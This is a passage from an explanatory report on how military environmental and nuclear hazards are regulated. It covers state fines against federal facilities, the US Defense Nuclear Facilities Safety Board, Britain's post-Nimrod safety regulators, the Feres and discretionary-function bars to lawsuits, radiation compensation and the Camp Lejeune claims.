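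The Departments of Energy and Defense did win concessions. They told Congress that full compliance was impossible, partly because nobody knew how to treat some radioactive waste safely, and a presidential veto was a real threat. Congress agreed to wait three years before allowing fines for storing mixed waste, which is both radioactive and chemically hazardous. After that, the Department of Energy would still be exempt from those fines as long as it followed an approved treatment plan and the order enforcing it. The law mostly did not cover waste on Navy ships until it came ashore. Percival thought the Supreme Court had strengthened the agencies' bargaining position, because without a new law they would owe no punitive fines.

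The table shows what a state could do to a federal facility under each waiver. It relies on the courts' interpretations where they exist, and on Breen for orders from state agencies.

| Waiver | Permit | Order | Coercive fine | Punitive fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act 1970, Clean Water Act 1972 | No | From a court, to enforce pollution limits | Not decided in 1976 | Not decided in 1976 |
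| RCRA 1976 | Yes | From a court; doubtful from a state agency | Yes | No |
| Clean Air Act 1977 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Appeal courts disagree |
| Clean Water Act 1977 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| RCRA 1992 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What the waivers leave out

The 1992 act did not cover water pollution, because the bill already before Congress dealt only with hazardous waste and other committees were in charge of the Clean Water Act. Percival expected Congress to amend that law soon, perhaps in its next session. Knorr reported in *Requirements?...What Sanctions?* in 1994 that a Senate committee had recommended the change. Congress has never made it, so the Navy could tell Hawaii in 2022 that it was unable to pay a fine for sewage discharges.

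Whether a military base can be fined for air pollution depends on where it is. Like the Clean Water Act, the Clean Air Act refers to "any process and sanction", words that Souter had read as covering only coercive fines. But as Knorr pointed out, the air law lacks the water law's extra sentence limiting civil penalties, and the House committee that drafted the clause in 1977 wrote that federal facilities could face civil penalties. In 1999 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Tennessee could impose a punitive fine on a federal facility under the Clean Air Act. In 2003 the Eleventh Circuit ruled against Jacksonville, Florida, which wanted to fine the Navy. Hughes predicted in 2006 that federal facilities would soon be paying such fines, but the Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement between the two courts.

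EPA's position is weaker than a state's, because the Justice Department will not let it sue another federal agency. The department argues that the Constitution puts the whole executive branch under one president, who can settle a dispute between EPA and the Navy without a judge. Before 1992 the department objected even to EPA issuing orders to other agencies. Percival quotes a lawyer who described EPA as limited to "arm twisting and cajolery". Percival thought the Supreme Court had undermined the department's constitutional argument in 1988, when it upheld the appointment of a prosecutor whom the president could not freely dismiss (*Morrison v. Olson*).

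The 1992 act only partly solved this problem. EPA can now order an agency to comply with hazardous waste law, but if the agency ignores the order, EPA still cannot go to court, although a state or a citizens' group can. The attorneys general also described a procedure that lets the Secretary of Defense temporarily suspend another agency's action that would seriously harm military readiness. If the two agencies cannot agree, the president decides.

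States have a different problem, intergovernmental immunity. The Hanford site in Washington State made plutonium for nuclear weapons, and many of its workers later fell ill. It is often impossible to prove that a particular cancer came from a particular job. In 2018 the state passed a law that presumed certain illnesses to be work-related if the person had worked at Hanford for the federal government, directly or through a contractor, for at least one eight-hour shift. The presumption did not cover state employees or people who worked on the site for other private firms.

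The federal government sued, and in *United States v. Washington* (2022) the Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down. The state relied on an old federal statute that let states apply their workers' compensation laws to federal land "in the same way and to the same extent" as elsewhere. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for the Court that the statute did not clearly permit a law that singled out the federal government and its contractors for higher costs. By then, the legislature had replaced the law with a more general one.

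The ruling shows a weakness in the demand for the same law, because equal treatment also rules out stricter rules for the military. Equal treatment works for a fuel tank or a sewage plant, which companies also run, but it works badly for a plutonium plant, which may have no private equivalent in the state. If a hazard exists only at a military site, a rule written for that site will look like discrimination unless Congress has expressly allowed it.

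Contractors can also pass their fines back to the government. Many contracts at federal plants entitled them to automatic reimbursement, according to Percival, so taxpayers bore the cost and the companies had little reason to change. Rockwell International, which had run the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado, was an exception. In 1992 it pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes, agreed to pay $18.5 million, and gave up its right to claim the money back.

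### How to write a waiver

Anyone drafting a safety law for the military should assume that government lawyers will read it as narrowly as they can. The law should name defence agencies both among those it binds and among those a regulator can penalise, because in 1992 the US Supreme Court held that the government was a "person" under one section of a law but not under another. It should also name contractors, stop them from charging their fines to the government, and say whether a state may write special rules for a hazard found only at a military site. It should list every remedy, including permits, inspections, agency orders, coercive fines and punitive fines, because omitting one is enough to lose it.

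A single clause covering all safety laws would be better than a separate clause in each. When Congress improves the wording of one law, government lawyers can cite the improvement as evidence that Congress meant less in the others. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio*, Souter noted that RCRA's chapter on underground tanks defined "person" to include the United States, and he used the contrast to read the rest of RCRA more narrowly. But the tank chapter had its own waiver, which Congress did not update in 1992. Ten years later the attorneys general complained that the Department of Defense was still refusing to pay fines over its tanks, and Congress eventually had to amend that chapter too.

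## The case for an independent expert body with access to secrets

Workers at the Pantex Plant in Texas take nuclear warheads apart. A better waiver would make it easier for the state to fine the plant, but state inspectors would still lack security clearances and training in how plutonium and high explosive behave. Pantex's managers have both, but they also have a production schedule to meet. Supporters of independent oversight therefore want a permanent body of experts who can see the secrets but do not work for anyone who has to deliver the weapons.

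The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which argued against an outside regulator in 1998, is an independent expert body with access to secrets. It can only advise the Secretary of Energy, who makes the final decision and can ignore its advice.

### The Board's members and powers

According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the urgency of building weapons during the Cold War had put production ahead of safety. After the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, lawmakers doubted that the Department of Energy could oversee its own plants, and Congress created the Board in September 1988.

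The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has five seats. Under its statute (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2023), the president nominates civilians who are respected experts in nuclear safety, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. No more than three members may belong to the same party, and none may work for the Department of Energy or have significant financial ties to it or its contractors. In mid-2025 the Board had about 110 staff, roughly two-thirds of them in technical posts.

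The Secretary of Energy must give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to the plants, people and information it considers necessary. The secretary can refuse access only to people who lack a security clearance or do not need the information for their work. The Board can also subpoena witnesses and documents and require the secretary to report to it, even on classified matters. According to Sosson, the department typically hands over more than 3,000 documents a year. In return, the Board may not publish anything that the law protects from disclosure.

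The Board has resident inspectors at five sites, including Pantex and Los Alamos. They watch the work every day and write weekly reports, which the Board puts on its website. In 2020 GAO counted only ten inspectors, while the Board was responsible for over 150 facilities at ten sites.

The Board cannot give orders or impose fines. It must review the design of a new plant before construction begins, but under the statute nothing it does, or fails to do, may delay construction. Its remit also excludes the safety of the weapons themselves, although it may see information about them when it needs to.

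### From a finding to a repair

The Board's most formal tool is a recommendation to the secretary. It issued its latest in January 2024, about vehicles that carry radioactive material around the Los Alamos site. The department requires its contractors to identify what accidents could happen on such trips and how to prevent them. The Board found that Los Alamos had not analysed some possible accidents, such as a vehicle crashing off a steep cliff, and that its safety controls were inadequate. It asked the department to correct the site's safety document and strengthen the department's own rules for transport within sites.

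The statute sets out what happens to a recommendation.

1. The Board sends the secretary a draft with its evidence and allows 30 days for comments.
2. It sends the final version and publishes it, without any classified material, so that the public can comment too.
3. The secretary has 45 days, or 90 with an extension, to accept or reject it in writing and publish the answer.
4. If the secretary rejects any part, the Board must reaffirm or revise its recommendation. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and send them to six committees of Congress.
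5. If the secretary accepts, the department has 90 days to write a plan, which it can extend by 45 days, and a year to carry it out.

The secretary can take longer by explaining the delay to Congress. The secretary can also report to the president and Congress that the budget makes the work impracticable, or that the work would interfere with meeting the annual requirements for the weapons stockpile. If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health, the president decides instead of the secretary.

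If the secretary had accepted the Los Alamos recommendation at once, these deadlines would have expired around the autumn of 2025, even with every extension. In April 2026 the department still listed transport within its sites among its ongoing safety priorities.

An earlier recommendation, on the department's nuclear safety rules, took longer. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Recommendation 2020-01* (2020) appeared for public comment in March 2020, so the secretary had until June at the latest to give a first answer. The secretary accepted it in 2021, so either the first answer was late or it was not a full acceptance. Five years later the recommendation was still on the department's list, along with one from 2019 about the tritium plants at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, and the Board was still pressing the department about ageing buildings and equipment. The number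 of acceptances is therefore a poor measure of the Board's success, because a secretary can accept a recommendation and leave the problem unsolved for years.

The Board gets more of its results by letter. In the 2024 fiscal year it sent the department 20 letters with technical reports attached, and half required a reply. One concerned a plutonium plant the department is building at Savannah River. The designers had assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire with their own senses and get out before the radiation reached them. The Board pointed out that the department's other plutonium plants did not rely on this assumption, and asked for a written report and a briefing. A state inspector would probably not have seen the design at that stage, and might not have known how other plutonium plants protect their workers.

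### Order 140.1

In 2018 the department tried to reduce what the Board could see. Since 1996 its staff had used a manual for dealing with the Board, the first version of which the two agencies had developed together. In May the department replaced the manual with Order 140.1, which it wrote largely on its own because it regarded the order as an internal document. Deputy Secretary Dan Brouillette told a public hearing that the manual had blurred the line between the department, which owns and regulates the plants, and its outside advisers. He was right in at least one respect, because under the manual the Board could accept or reject the department's plans for carrying out recommendations, a power the statute does not give it.

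The order went well beyond correcting that error. In a letter to Energy Secretary Rick Perry, the Board's acting chairman, Hamilton (2018), set out four objections:

- The order exempted plants that the department rated as less hazardous, and any activity that it considered no threat to public health.
- It defined the public as people outside the site boundary, which left out the workers.
- It dropped the statute's words "as the Board considers necessary", so the department would decide what the Board needed to see.
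- It let the department withhold drafts and keep the Board out of internal discussions, although Congress wanted the Board's opinion on new designs before the department made its decisions.

Staff at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2018) estimated that the order could limit oversight to 29 per cent of the department's defence nuclear facilities. It would have ended oversight at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground nuclear waste repository in New Mexico.

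Perry replied that the order did not hinder cooperation. Department officials also tried to reassure the Board at a hearing in Albuquerque. According to the Weapons Complex Monitor, Hamilton said there that it seemed they "really didn't mean what they wrote, or they really won't follow what they wrote". GAO later sided with the Board on the main point. It found that the order restricted access in ways the statute did not, and that the order broke with the long-standing practice of letting Board staff attend certain safety meetings at Pantex in which experts look for weaknesses in the procedures for handling warheads.

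Congress settled most of the dispute in December 2019. According to the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023), Congress replaced the Board's right to "ready access" with a right to "prompt and unfettered access" to every facility, regardless of the hazard category the department assigns. The new law also expressly made workers' safety part of the Board's mission. Twice a year, the Board and the secretary must each report to Congress's defence committees every written request for information that the secretary has refused.

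The department issued a revised order in June 2020. GAO still worried that officials could withhold information by deciding the Board's staff did not need it. The department and the Board later signed an agreement that limits refusals to a few cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *Deal Makes Clear DOE to Fully Cooperate With DNFSB Fact Finding*.

The Board could not compel the department to do anything, but it ended up with stronger rights than it had before the order. It could hold public hearings and send its objections to the congressional committees that write the department's laws, and those committees were willing to act. Congress still took nineteen months to change the law, during which the order stayed in force.

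The Board had its own problems in the same years. Two outside assessments in 2018 found that its members were divided and got on badly, that staff had lost confidence in them, and that its work with Congress and the department had suffered. A body that can only persuade is badly weakened when its experts cannot agree. By September 2025 the Board had carried out 36 of the 41 improvements that GAO and the other reviewers had recommended.

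### The loss of Nimrod XV230

Britain took a different approach after an air accident. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of a type more than thirty years old, caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had caught fire on an exposed hot pipe, as Charles Haddon-Cave explained in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, and enemy action played no part. Haddon-Cave, a barrister and later a judge, had led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

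BAE Systems and the ministry's Nimrod team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes Haddon-Cave calling it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Having an independent adviser was evidently not enough to catch these problems.

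The Air Force had also received a warning eight years before the fire. In the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave wrote that senior officers had asked the Inspectorate of Flight Safety to review the Nimrod fleet. The review team reported in July 1998 that the force had too few people, was losing experience, and had to meet growing demands with "ever-reducing resources". Notes of a meeting that September dismissed the team's concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

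The ministry then spent years cutting costs. Its logistics organisation, which supported the aircraft, had to save 20 per cent in five years while the forces fought in Iraq and Afghanistan. The ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the Royal Air Force and let full airworthiness audits lapse. The Inspectorate of Flight Safety, which had produced the warning, also disappeared. A former senior officer told the inquiry that by 2004 an officer had to be "on top of your budget, if you wanted to get ahead".

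The 1998 review failed even though its expert advisers had full access to the aircraft. The inspectors worked within the organisation they were criticising. Nobody had to publish their findings or publicly explain why the Air Force was rejecting them, as the US Energy Secretary must do with the Board's recommendations. The ministry could also abolish the inspectorate without asking Parliament.

### British regulators inside the ministry

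Haddon-Cave wanted a single regulator for military aviation, with its own staff and money, and the Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. The Military Aviation Authority began work on 1 April 2010 under an air marshal. The ministry's *MAA Charter* made the regulator "independent and autonomous" but kept it in the ministry. Engineers responsible for airworthiness can take concerns to the regulator without going through their commanders.

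Ministers agreed "in principle" to the recommendation to ring-fence the regulator's resources, but left its money and staff to the ministry's ordinary planning. In 2012, an external audit panel reported in *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* that most of the reforms it had examined were complete, and that those responsible for air safety recognised the regulator's authority. But the regulator had never been fully staffed, and the team that ran its database of accidents and near misses was too busy with other work to make full use of the data.

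In 2015 the Ministry of Defence merged its aviation regulator with its regulators for land, sea, explosives and other hazards to form the Defence Safety Authority. The ministry's *Charter for the Defence Safety Authority* (2023) lets the authority's director general go directly to the defence secretary if the ministry is not dealing with a safety concern. The authority's nuclear branch is the closest British counterpart to the American Board. It covers naval reactors as well as the nuclear weapons programme, and it can take enforcement action.

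The authority's inspectors can stop work, including flying. Suppose an inspector sees a crew preparing to take off in a helicopter with a fuel leak. Under the Defence Safety Authority's *DSA 01.3 Enforcement* (2025), the inspector can issue an Immediate Stop Notice on the spot, even by word of mouth. The inspector only has to judge that there is an immediate risk to life or the environment, and doesn't need to show that the crew has broken a rule or get the director general's approval. For a less immediate danger, the regulator can issue a Prohibit Notice, which stops the activity until the unit has corrected the problem. The unit can appeal, but it normally has to obey the notice in the meantime.

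Under an exception for military operations, a commander with the right authority may continue despite a Prohibit Notice after judging that the operational benefit outweighs the remaining risk. This is understandable in war, when grounding an aircraft could leave soldiers without support, but it weakens the protection in the circumstances that led to the reform. Nimrod XV230 was on a mission over Afghanistan when it caught fire, so a commander might have been able to keep it flying even if a regulator had tried to ground it beforehand.

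The Defence Safety Authority's own assessments suggest that stop notices do little about slower problems. Its *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026) rated safety "limited" at five of the eight defence organisations in its summary, including the Army and the Navy, and rated environmental protection "limited" at all eight. It found that most failures came from people not applying existing policy. The same weaknesses, such as poor risk assessment and supervision, had appeared in the authority's reports for three years. The ministry's senior safety committee had taken little visible collective action on the previous year's report.

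There were fewer safety-related deaths than in previous years, and submarine safety was improving. The Air Force's main command also got a better safety rating than the Army or the Navy. That fits the view that the aviation reforms worked, but the evidence is weak because the aviation regulator covers the aircraft of all three services.

### The Pentagon's test office

Congress also combined internal access with outside reporting in US weapons testing. By the early 1980s, many legislators distrusted the armed services' tests of their own new weapons, because a service could lose a programme it wanted if the results were bad. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in the Department of Defense. The president appoints a civilian director with the Senate's consent. The director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and also to Congress, rather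 than to the officials who buy weapons.

In an operational test, ordinary troops use a new weapon under realistic combat conditions. For a major weapon, the director must approve the test plan in advance and has access to the department's records. Afterwards the director reports on whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat, which includes whether it is safe and reliable. The department may not go beyond low-rate production until the secretary and Congress's defence committees have this report.

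The director therefore has more influence over a weapon than the Board has over a new plutonium plant, because the Board cannot delay the plant's construction. But the director cannot cancel a weapon, and "low-rate" production can still be large. The Pentagon received hundreds of F-35 fighters before it approved full-rate production in March 2024. The secretary also controls the office's staffing and has cut it sharply since 2025.

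### Published advice and internal orders

The power to stop work is most useful against immediate danger. A British inspector can ground a leaking aircraft the same day. The Board's inspectors can raise a danger informally, and managers may well fix it, but if they refuse, the Board has to persuade the secretary or the president. At a plant that handles plutonium, an expert trusted with the secrets should probably also be able to halt a dangerous job for a few hours. The Board's old worry about long hearings and appeals does not apply to a short halt ordered by a cleared inspector.

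Stopping work helps much less with old buildings, staff shortages and weak supervision, which take years and money to correct. Publishing the advice helps with these problems but may not be enough. The British authority also publishes its annual report, yet the ministry left the same weaknesses in place for three years. The Energy Secretary must accept or reject each of the Board's recommendations by a deadline and explain any rejection to Congress. When the department tried to restrict the Board's access, the Board could also cite a clear promise of access in its statute. The British authority's powers, by contrast, come from a charter that the defence secretary can amend.

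Yet the duty to answer has not produced quick repairs at the American plants either. A statute also cannot protect a board from a government that leaves its seats empty. The Board needs three members for a quorum, but by August 2025 three of its five seats were vacant. If the president does not fill a seat, the law requires only a report to a Senate committee explaining why.

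## The case for courts, liability and forced disclosure

A family with a polluted well can sue the military even if a president who dislikes the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board leaves its seats empty, or a legislature cuts a regulator's budget. If a judge lets the case go ahead, the military usually has to hand over documents, and its officials have to answer questions under oath. Supporters of this route also point to criminal law, because an official has to serve a prison sentence personally, while an agency can pay a fine with public money.

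Advocates of legal remedies have a good point about independence, but judges and Congress have barred the people most exposed to military hazards from many of those remedies.

### Citizen suits and disclosure

Most American pollution laws let private citizens sue anyone who is breaking them, including a federal agency. The citizens usually have to give 60 days' notice, and they cannot sue if a regulator is already pursuing the same violation in court. They can win an order to comply, but no damages for themselves. The environmental groups in *LEAF v. Hodel* used this right and won their ruling eleven months after the Department of Energy admitted the mercury releases at Y-12, which was faster than any other route described here.

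Citizens can sue only over violations they know about, so they depend on disclosure. Water permits help because they require a base to measure its discharges and file public reports. Other disclosure laws have the same gaps as the laws on fines. A 1986 statute makes companies report their toxic chemical releases each year, but its definition of "person" omits federal agencies. Agencies began reporting only because President Bill Clinton ordered them to in 1993, and a later president can withdraw such an order. The government can also stop some suits by invoking secrecy.

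### Service members and the *Feres* rule

People who want compensation need a different waiver, the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, under which the government can be liable for its employees' negligence "in the same manner and to the same extent as a private individual". One of the Act's exceptions covers combat in wartime, which seems to imply that a soldier could sue over an accident in peacetime.

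In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court rejected that reading in three cases. One soldier died in a barracks fire, and his executor blamed a heating plant that she said the Army knew, or should have known, was defective. Another had an abdominal operation in an Army hospital, and eight months later surgeons removed a 30-inch towel marked "Medical Department U. S. Army" from his stomach. A third died after allegedly negligent treatment by Army surgeons. The Court held that the government is not liable for injuries to service members that arise from "activity incident to service".

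Justice Robert Jackson reasoned that no private individual commands an army, so there was no private liability to compare with the government's. The Act applies the law of the state where the negligence happened, which he thought made little sense for soldiers, who cannot choose where they serve. He also noted that Congress already paid benefits to injured soldiers and their families. The widow in the third case stood to receive more than $22,000, while the state's law capped damages at $15,000. Jackson conceded that nothing showed what Congress had intended, and wrote that if the Court was wrong, "Congress possesses a ready remedy".

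Congress has made little use of that remedy. Since the end of 2019, service members have been able to file claims for malpractice in military hospitals, but the Department of Defense decides those claims itself. *Statement of Paul F. Figley* (2019) urged a House subcommittee to leave the rule alone. The Justice Department's brief in *Richards v. United States* argued that changing the rule would disrupt a uniform system of benefits and "seriously interfere with the military mission".

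Benefits may well support an injured soldier better than years of litigation would, but they are a poor way to find out what went wrong. A soldier can collect them without proving negligence, so no court examines the heating plant or reaches a verdict that the Army would have to explain.

### Fallout and the discretionary-function defence

*Feres* does not apply to civilians who live near a base or a test site, but they face another exception in the Tort Claims Act. This exception bars claims based on an official's use of discretion, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". Congress wanted to stop judges from second-guessing policy, but the courts have read the exception so broadly that it also protects many ordinary safety decisions.

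Between 1951 and 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission exploded more than a hundred atomic bombs in the open air in Nevada. Nearly 1,200 people later sued over some 500 deaths and injuries they blamed on the fallout. The trial judge heard 24 test claims and in 1984 ruled against the government on nine of them. He found that officials had monitored the fallout too little and not warned people properly. They had decided, for instance, not to test milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern".

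The Tenth Circuit's *Allen v. United States* (1987) reversed all nine awards without deciding whether the government had been negligent or whether fallout had caused the cancers. The appeal judges reasoned as follows:

1. Congress had told the commission to protect public health but had left it to decide how, so the commission's safety plans were an exercise of discretion.
2. Nobody had shown that staff at the test site disobeyed a specific instruction in those plans.
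3. If the plans left the staff free to do more, then their decision not to do more was also an exercise of discretion.

The court described the plaintiffs' whole case as an argument that "the government could have made better plans", which it called "probably correct" but not enough. Judge Monroe McKay agreed that Supreme Court precedent required this result, but called the Tort Claims Act "largely a false promise" for anything more serious than "fender benders" and perhaps medical malpractice.

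Under the ruling, an agency that writes its own safety rules can reduce its liability by making them vague. Suppose one manual requires a radiation officer to test the milk in every town within a hundred miles after each explosion, and another requires only suitable steps to protect health. An officer who tests no milk has violated the first manual, and a sick child's family can argue that the exception does not apply. Under the second manual, the officer has used discretion, and the family will probably lose. A legislature can prevent agencies from limiting their liability this way by putting specific duties in the statute.

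Uranium miners lost on the same ground after arguing that federal agencies had set no safety standards for the mines and had not warned them of known dangers, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Begay v. United States* (1985). In 1998, landowners who blamed an Air Force base near Roswell, New Mexico, for solvent in their wells also lost because of the exception, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Aragon v. United States* (1998).

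Claims over property have sometimes done better. In *McKay v. United States* (1983), reported in the Environmental Law Reporter, an appeal court held that the government and two contractors could be liable under state law for radioactive contamination of land near the Rocky Flats plant. Superfund also lets a town recover what it spends on a clean-up without proving that the polluter was careless. New Brighton, Minnesota, brought such a claim over chemicals from an Army ammunition plant. According to Connor, the government settled in 1988 for more than $9 million, and agreed to build a water treatment system costing over $4 million and to pay for running it. A town's clean-up costs are easier to prove than the cause of a resident's cancer, and a resident who does prove the cause may still lose to the discretionary-function defence.

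### Prosecuting individuals

Criminal law avoids these problems because the defendant is a person rather than the government. The best-known military case came from Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, where three civilian engineers, William Dee, Robert Lentz and Carl Gepp, managed the development of chemical weapons for the Army. A jury convicted them under the hazardous waste law, RCRA, of storing or disposing of dangerous chemicals without a permit.

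Dee, Lentz and Gepp had received several warnings, according to the Fourth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Dee* (1990). The Army had brought 200 leaking canisters of a weapons chemical to their pilot plant in 1980 and cancelled the weapon by 1981. In May 1983 a safety inspector told Lentz and Gepp that the roof might collapse and that they should move the chemical. They did nothing, and four months later a corner of the building fell in and crushed several drums, and the chemical ran into the floor drains. Employees complained about the smell for months before Gepp had the containers moved outside. Inspectors had also warned Dee and Lentz about chemicals in an older plant that had closed in 1978. Dee testified that he did not consider that cleanup a priority.

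The engineers argued that, as federal employees, they shared the government's immunity. The appeals court found "simply no merit" in this, because RCRA applies to any "individual" and immunity does not protect officials from prosecution for their own crimes. It also rejected the argument that sloppy storage is not a crime, and Lentz and Dee's argument that they could not "inherit an environmental crime" from earlier managers.

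Each man got a light sentence of three years' probation and 1,000 hours of community service. Still, the case moved quickly compared with the fallout litigation. *The Aberdeen Three*, a University of Virginia teaching case, dates the plant's shutdown to March 1986 and the sentences to May 1989. The case also frightened people. The law-journal article *Environmental Crimes* called such prosecutions "a threat to federal employees" and gave a second example from the same period, a civilian at Fort Drum, New York, whom a jury convicted of failing to report the disposal of old cans of paint.

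But a prosecutor is less independent than an injured family. Federal prosecutors work for the Justice Department, which also defends the military against damages claims and will not let EPA sue the military. State prosecutors do not answer to the president, but federal officials can sometimes claim immunity from state charges over their official duties. A federal appeals court has also held that RCRA does not let a state prosecute a federal agency. Companies lack that protection, as the Rocky Flats contractor's guilty plea showed. Prosecutors also tend to charge the manager who ignored an inspector, while the officials who set the waste disposal budget are much harder to charge.

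### Radiation compensation

After the courts turned them away, the fallout victims had to ask Congress for money. The Tenth Circuit had pointed out that "administrative and legislative remedies" remained. Three years later Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, which included an apology. The Act offered $50,000 to people who had lived downwind of the Nevada tests and $100,000 to uranium miners. Applicants had to show that they had lived or worked in a listed place during a specified period and later developed a listed disease. They did not have to prove negligence, or even that radiation had caused their illness.

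A list is quick to apply but leaves people out. The 1990 Act did not cover New Mexico residents near the site of the first atomic explosion, in July 1945. The programme lapsed in 2024, and the Justice Department stopped taking new claims. Congress renewed it in July 2025 and added New Mexico, more of the areas downwind of Nevada, and some communities near waste from the wartime bomb project. Some families therefore waited 80 years to qualify for payments that now range from $25,000 to $100,000.

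By 17 November 2026 the Justice Department (2026) had awarded more than $1 billion to newly eligible people. It had received over 67,000 claims since the renewal and approved more than 14,000, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Radiation Compensation Program Awards Top $1 Billion* (2026). A month earlier, nearly 50,000 claims were pending, according to WBAP's *Nearly 50,000 Nuclear Exposure Claims Pending As DOJ Approves $859M* (2026). The renewal is temporary, and people have to apply by the end of 2027. Obee's *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here* (2026) describes a bill to expand the programme again, which Guam's delegate to Congress, James Moylan, introduced in August 2026.

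### Camp Lejeune

The largest dispute concerns Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina, where solvents and benzene contaminated the drinking water between 1953 and 1987. Short (2026) reports in *Settling with one hand, litigating with other* that two of the base's eight water systems carried the chemicals throughout, and a third did during shortages. Laboratories warned the base about solvents in the early 1980s, and it closed the worst wells in 1984 and 1985.

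Mary Freshwater lived at Camp Lejeune with her family in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when the contamination was at its peak. She lost two infant sons to birth defects and died of leukaemia in 2013. In September 2026 the government paid her daughter Lori $400,000 for Mary's death, according to Roll Call's *Settlement of Camp Lejeune case shows dilemma facing many victims* (2026). Lori had to pay a 20 per cent legal fee and share the rest with her brother. Her suits over the two babies were still pending.

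Earlier suits had met all of these obstacles and failed. *Feres* barred the marines' claims. In 2016 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed their families' claims, citing the discretionary-function exception and a North Carolina law that ends a polluter's liability ten years after its last harmful act. Few cancers develop and lead to a lawsuit within that time. In 2019 the Navy rejected more than 4,000 claims filed with it directly.

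The Camp Lejeune Justice Act of 2022 removed these obstacles for this one base. Anyone, including veterans, who had spent at least 30 days there during the contamination had two years to file a claim with the Navy, and could sue if the Navy had not settled it after six months. The government may not use the discretionary-function defence or the ten-year limit. Claimants need only show that the water was "at least as likely as not" to have caused their illness.

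In September 2023 the government added a faster procedure, the "elective option", with fixed payments. Someone with kidney cancer, leukaemia or one of three other cancers can receive $150,000 after less than a year on the base, $300,000 after one to five years, and $450,000 after more than five. For a second group of illnesses, including Parkinson's disease, each payment is $50,000 lower. The government adds $100,000 if the illness was fatal.

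Roll Call reported that by mid-September 2026 people had filed 408,500 claims with the Navy. The government had made 3,637 offers worth $1.08 billion and had paid $872 million to 2,822 people, less than 1% of claimants. Another 3,784 cases were in court.

The government blames missing paperwork. In June, the Justice Department told the court in its *Notice of CLJA Settlement Status Pursuant to Court Order* (2026) that only about 13,000 claims named a qualifying illness and came with at least three supporting documents. More than 88 per cent of those still lacked sufficient evidence. Some claims are surely weak, and the Justice Department settled one of the court's test cases for $405. But a family may struggle to prove where it lived in 1962, and the government is largely responsible for the long delay.

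The first trial under the Act began in October 2026, more than four years after Congress passed it. The judge had not ruled when a second trial was due to start on 9 November (Weston, 2026, *Camp Lejeune litigation gains momentum as judge allows evidence from first trial*). At the second trial, the government cited claims totalling $330 trillion, a figure that campaigners disputed. Frank Bove, a federal scientist, also challenged the government's interpretation of research on kidney cancer (Weston, 2026, *DOJ cites $330 trillion in Camp Lejeune claims*). The government was contesting the science on kidney cancer even though it pays other claimants with the disease up to $550,000 without a trial.

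Injured people may be able to sue without permission, but they still depend on politicians to be paid. Judges gave both sides until 30 October to agree on a framework for settling the remaining claims. The deadline passed without a public announcement, according to Weston (2026), in *DOJ says it will not reconsider Camp Lejeune Elective Option determinations*. Earlier in October, President Donald Trump had promised a campaign rally that he would settle all legitimate claims if his party won both houses of Congress. "If we don't win, there's no money," he said, according to Short.

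### Deterrence and documents

These payments came too late to make anyone clean up the water at Camp Lejeune or stop the tests in Nevada. The base had closed its worst wells 37 years before the Act, and open-air testing in Nevada had ended 28 years before Congress compensated anyone. The officials responsible had mostly retired or died. Damages under the Tort Claims Act also usually come from the government's general fund for court judgments, so President George H. W. Bush's objection to paying fines from that fund applies to them too.

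Damages could still deter if commanders expected their successors to face large claims. That seems unlikely when a commander serves for two or three years and any payment comes decades later, if Congress approves it at all.

Lawsuits are more useful for uncovering what happened. The fallout plaintiffs recovered nothing in court, but the trial judge's opinion, about 200 pages long, sets out what the commission measured, what it chose not to measure and what it told the public. The appeal court never refuted his findings on negligence, because it found them irrelevant to immunity. Those findings probably made it harder for Congress to ignore the victims.

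Prosecutions are better timed than damages, since the managers at Aberdeen were still responsible for the chemicals when investigators arrived. But fear of prison may lead a manager to hide a spill, so a law that relies on personal liability should protect people who report problems promptly. For a hazard that is still growing, the citizen suit looks like the strongest of these tools. The plaintiff does not have to be sick, a court can order a plant to change what it is doing now, and neither *Feres* nor the discretionary-function exception blocks the suit. But it requires a law that binds the military and enough public information for somebody to notice a violation.

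## Did self-regulation keep people safe, and how did the harm come to light?

Hanford, Fernald, Rocky Flats and the Nevada Test Site in the United States and Mayak in the Soviet Union all operated without an outside regulator. Detailed studies by health researchers, journalists and official inquiries show that each released large amounts of radioactive material and that the public found out late. Neighbours could not go to court over the pollution until they knew about it. This record is evidence against the argument, made by defenders of self-regulation, that the people who run a dangerous plant can be trusted to control it because they understand it best. How many people fell ill from the releases is much less certain.

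### Hanford and the Green Run

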